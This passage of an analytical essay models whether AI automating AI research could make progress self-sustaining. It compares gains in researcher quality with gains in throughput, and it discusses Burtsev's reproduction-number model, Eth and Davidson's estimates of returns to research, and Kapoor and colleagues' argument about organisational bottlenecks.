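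The threshold also depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss 700-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. Using that rate instead of threefold a year would lower the return to research to 0.85 and raise the threshold to 18%.

### The routes side by side

The same estimates allow a rough comparison of quality with throughput. Nobody has published this comparison, and it uses an invented split of research spending, with 30% going to staff, 50% to experiments and 20% to running agents. As before, each share stands in for the elasticity of research effort to that input.

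Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, which raises capability by 6.5%. If the exponent $\gamma$, which converts capability into copies, is 0.15 to 0.3, that gain is equivalent to 1 to 2% more AI labour. Agents account for 20% of research effort, so effort rises by 0.2 to 0.4%. If the same research also makes a model of given capability 1% cheaper to run, the laboratory can run 1% more copies, which adds 0.2%. If each experiment also needs 1% less compute, the laboratory can run 1% more experiments, which adds 0.5%.

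| Effect of 1% more efficiency | Calculation | Rise in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| More capable agents | $0.2 \times (0.15 \text{ to } 0.3) \times 6.5$ | 0.2 to 0.4% |
| Cheaper copies of agents | $0.2 \times 1$ | 0.2% |
| Cheaper experiments | $0.5 \times 1$ | 0.5% |
| Total | | 0.9 to 1.1% |

With a return to research of 1, the three effects must total more than 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. More capable agents contribute only 0.2 to 0.4, far too little on their own, and all three effects together come to almost exactly 1. At face value, this counts against the idea that only quality matters, because the largest contribution comes from cheaper experiments, which don't improve anyone's judgement.

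But the total almost certainly counts cheaper experiments twice. The return of 1 compares progress with the growth in researchers and chips. In the same years, better algorithms probably let each chip run more experiments of a given kind, and this helped to produce the progress in the first place. The return of 1 therefore already includes the benefit of cheaper experiments. The simplest correction is to leave out the 0.5, which reduces the total to between 0.4 and 0.6. (If test models have to grow along with the final model, experiments never got cheaper, and the 0.5 disappears for that reason instead.)

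Cheaper copies don't raise the same problem, because agents did hardly any research in the years the estimate is based on. After the correction, copies contribute between a third and a half of the feedback, and more capable agents contribute the rest.

The balance changes as laboratories spend more on agents. If agents take up a share $S$ of the research budget, better and cheaper agents together contribute

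$$S\,(1 + 6.5\gamma).$$

This exceeds 1 once $S$ reaches about 51% for a $\gamma$ of 0.15, or 34% for a $\gamma$ of 0.3. Without the cheaper copies, the contribution is only $6.5\gamma S$, which at the lower $\gamma$ stays just below 1 even if the laboratory spends its entire research budget on running agents. By these estimates, gains in quality could be enough when combined with cheaper copies, but might never be enough alone.

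These percentages are very uncertain, partly because budget shares are only a rough guide to elasticities. If agents can't replace human judgement, laboratories may get less from each extra agent than the formula implies. The contribution from more capable agents also includes faster coding, so the part that comes from researcher quality is even smaller.

### A speed-up that cancels out

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion about throughput. Burtsev's model asks whether a small improvement in AI grows or fades as it passes from one generation of systems to the next. The answer depends on a *reproduction number*, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections:

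$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

Here $a$ is how much more productive research could become for each unit of AI research capability, $\chi$ is the fraction of this gain that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next system, and $\sigma$ is how much harder each unit of progress makes the next one. A small improvement grows from generation to generation if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 and fades if it is below.

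Suppose one more unit of capability could make research 20% more productive, but 60% of that benefit is realized, for a gain of 12%. The same unit of progress uses up some easy ideas, which makes further research 8% less productive. Then $\mathcal{R} = 0.12/0.08 = 1.5$, and improvements grow.

If an investor now gives the laboratory enough chips to double its throughput, the laboratory makes progress twice as fast, but it also uses up easy ideas twice as fast. $\mathcal{R}$ stays at 1.5. A laboratory at 0.7 would stay at 0.7 too. Burtsev's equation for a small lead $\xi$ over the expected path makes the cancellation visible:

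$$\dot{\xi}(t) = -v\sigma\,\xi(t) + v\chi a\,\xi(t-\tau).$$

The first term shrinks the lead because research has become harder, and the second increases it because AI has become more helpful, after a delay $\tau$. The speed of progress, $v$, multiplies both terms, so it can't change which has the larger effect.

The delay also limits how much throughput can help a laboratory that is already above the threshold. However large $v$ becomes, the lead can't grow faster than $\ln \mathcal{R}/\tau$. With $\mathcal{R} = 1.5$ and a delay of half a year, the lead takes at least ten months to double. The laboratory can raise this limit only by shortening the time between an improvement and its use in the next system, or by increasing $\mathcal{R}$.

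Cost reductions matter as well as quality, because Burtsev defines capability by the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks. A model that does the same work for half the price counts as more capable, even if its judgement is no better. Cheaper copies that result from AI research therefore belong in the feedback, $a$, rather than in $v$, and only throughput from outside the loop cancels. Burtsev also notes that extra compute can change $\mathcal{R}$ when it strengthens the feedback or lets more improvements through.

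### One speed-up or one that keeps growing

Burtsev's result fits with compounding throughput once we separate a single speed-up from one that grows as AI improves. Let the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency be proportional to

$$M A^{f-\beta},$$

where $M$ is a speed-up from outside, $f$ is the total strength of the feedback from AI progress, and $\beta$ again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. $M$ changes how fast the laboratory goes at every level of efficiency. Only $f - \beta$ determines whether it speeds up or slows down as efficiency rises.

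The table compares growth rates in two laboratories, both with $\beta = 0.5$. One gets a single tenfold speed-up and no feedback, while the other gets no initial speed-up but has feedback of 0.6. The rates are multiples of the rate before either change.

| Efficiency compared with the start | Single tenfold speed-up | Feedback of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 10 | 1 |
| 4 times | 5 | 1.1 |
| 46 times | 1.5 | 1.5 |
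| 1,000 times | 0.3 | 2 |

If efficiency had been tripling every year, the laboratory with the single speed-up would reach 46 times its starting efficiency in about a year, while the one with feedback would need almost three. The laboratory with feedback would still reach 1,000 times first, after about 4.5 years instead of 5.6. A single speed-up can therefore raise efficiency more than feedback does for years, so fast progress alone, including the doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic, is not proof that AI research has become self-sustaining.

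Quality and throughput can each come in either form:

| | Happens once | Grows with AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | The laboratory hires a much better chief scientist | Each new model chooses experiments better than the last |
| Throughput | An investor pays for more chips | Each new round of research makes agents cheaper to run |

Hiring a better chief scientist improves researcher quality, but it is a one-time gain, like buying chips or Fisher's randomised trials. Cheaper agents involve no gain in judgement, but they can help make the next generation cheaper still. Whether a gain feeds back into research can also depend on its source or change over time. Money for chips counts as feedback if better models earned it, and improvements to a kernel help speed up further improvements only until the kernel approaches its efficiency ceiling.

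The fifth step of the argument should therefore be about gains that grow with AI progress, whether in quality or in throughput. AI research differs from natural science in that its results can keep adding to the research effort that produces more of them. The difference is one of degree, because chip design also had some of this feedback. Researcher quality is still especially important when chips limit the number of experiments.

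Two lessons from natural science still apply in Burtsev's model. First, research gets harder as it advances, which can end even self-sustaining acceleration. In one version of the model, $\sigma$ rises without limit as a research approach nears exhaustion, so $\mathcal{R}$ eventually falls below 1 unless somebody finds a new approach. Second, discoveries spread. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each also gets 0.4 from the other's published results and shared tools. Neither could keep an improvement growing alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Scientists have relied on such exchange for centuries, and it means that someone measuring only one company could miss self-sustaining progress across the field.

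### Can feedback outrun the growing difficulty?

Eth and Davidson think progress in AI software can plausibly speed up even if chips stay fixed, once AI does all the research. They measure whether it will by $r$, the number of times AI software doubles for each doubling of the total research done on it, which plays the same role as the return to research. Under these conditions, progress speeds up if $r$ is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

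Eth and Davidson's best evidence is an Epoch AI analysis of how research effort improved image recognition, which gives an $r$ of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures cover only efficiency. Eth and Davidson raise them to roughly 1 to 4 because research also gives models new abilities and because several kinds of improvement multiply one another.

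The 15% threshold assumes a return to research of 1. With a return of 1.4, each ECI point would need to make research only 11% more productive. At the top of the image-recognition range, 6% would be enough, which is below the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues estimate. At the bottom, it would take 19%. The uncertainty about past returns to research is therefore enough by itself to change whether the 9% estimate meets the threshold, and AI's contribution has not yet been measured properly.

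However, all these estimates come from decades in which researchers had increasing computing power. Eth and Davidson accept that some of the progress may have come from the extra chips, and that researchers may have picked the easiest ideas at each new scale of computing. They reduce their range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed chips. The threshold is near the middle of this wide range, so the range supports "plausible" but hardly "likely".

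They think AI could work around a shortage of chips because abundant AI researchers could find bugs and design flaws before an experiment runs, pick more promising directions, analyse every result in depth, and stop a run as soon as they have the answer. Nearly all of these raise the gain from one experiment, which is researcher quality. So although their simple model needs no gains in researcher quality, their argument about the real world depends on them quite heavily.

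The other obstacle is the time it takes to train each new system, since a three-month run delays everything that depends on it. A laboratory can reduce this delay by using part of every efficiency gain to shorten its runs. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the laboratory could cut a three-month run to one month and use the remaining factor of 10 to train a stronger model. If it can keep doing this, the delay will keep shrinking, but each generation will be less capable than it could have been.

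Progress could also be very fast without accelerating. Suppose the first doubling of software takes one month and $r$ is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but the software still doubles five times in ten months and ends up about 30 times as good. With an $r$ of 3, each doubling would take only 63% as long as the one before.

On this view, ideas still get harder to find, as in natural science, and the only question is whether the research workforce grows quickly enough to compensate. The lesson that the slowest step sets the pace applies only in part, because AI is assumed to be able to do every intellectual step, which leaves chips and training time as the possible limits. AI agents working on their own may also run out of improvements sooner than people do, which Cunningham and colleagues mention as a reason to doubt that the past is a good guide even to how quickly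 ideas get harder to find. Many people who have used agents to optimise algorithms have noticed this. If this weakness lasts, estimates of returns based on human researchers will be too high for AI ones.

### People and organisations

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of societal change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on those capabilities. Their claim is about what happens after a laboratory has built a model, so it is compatible with self-sustaining acceleration inside the laboratory, a possibility they say they take seriously.

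The view is part of a broader one that Narayanan and Kapoor set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they don't mean the effects will be small.

The lessons of natural science still apply almost entirely outside the laboratory, since even an excellent drug designer has to wait for clinical trials. Organisations can also slow AI research itself, because it needs data centres. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A shortage of chips for experiments would make it harder for better or cheaper agents to speed up research.

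For research inside the laboratory, Kapoor and colleagues add some support to the original argument about quality. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If this continues, agents will keep getting cheaper and faster at the parts of research that a computer can score, while people still decide what to study. Human judgement would then increasingly limit progress, as in the second step of the argument, and the feedback from cheaper agents would weaken. But Kapoor and colleagues observed this gap in recent models, and it may not hold for later ones. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

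They also argue that finding a bottleneck shouldn't end the discussion. Suppose it takes four years to find a drug and eight to test it. Instant discovery would shorten the wait from twelve years to eight, and further progress in AI wouldn't shorten it any more. Halving the length of the trials would then bring it down to four. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask what prevents faster testing, including testing by computer simulation, and how regulators could change their procedures. Similarly, an AI company whose people can't review experiments as fast as agents produce them can change what people have to review instead of waiting for a model with better judgement.
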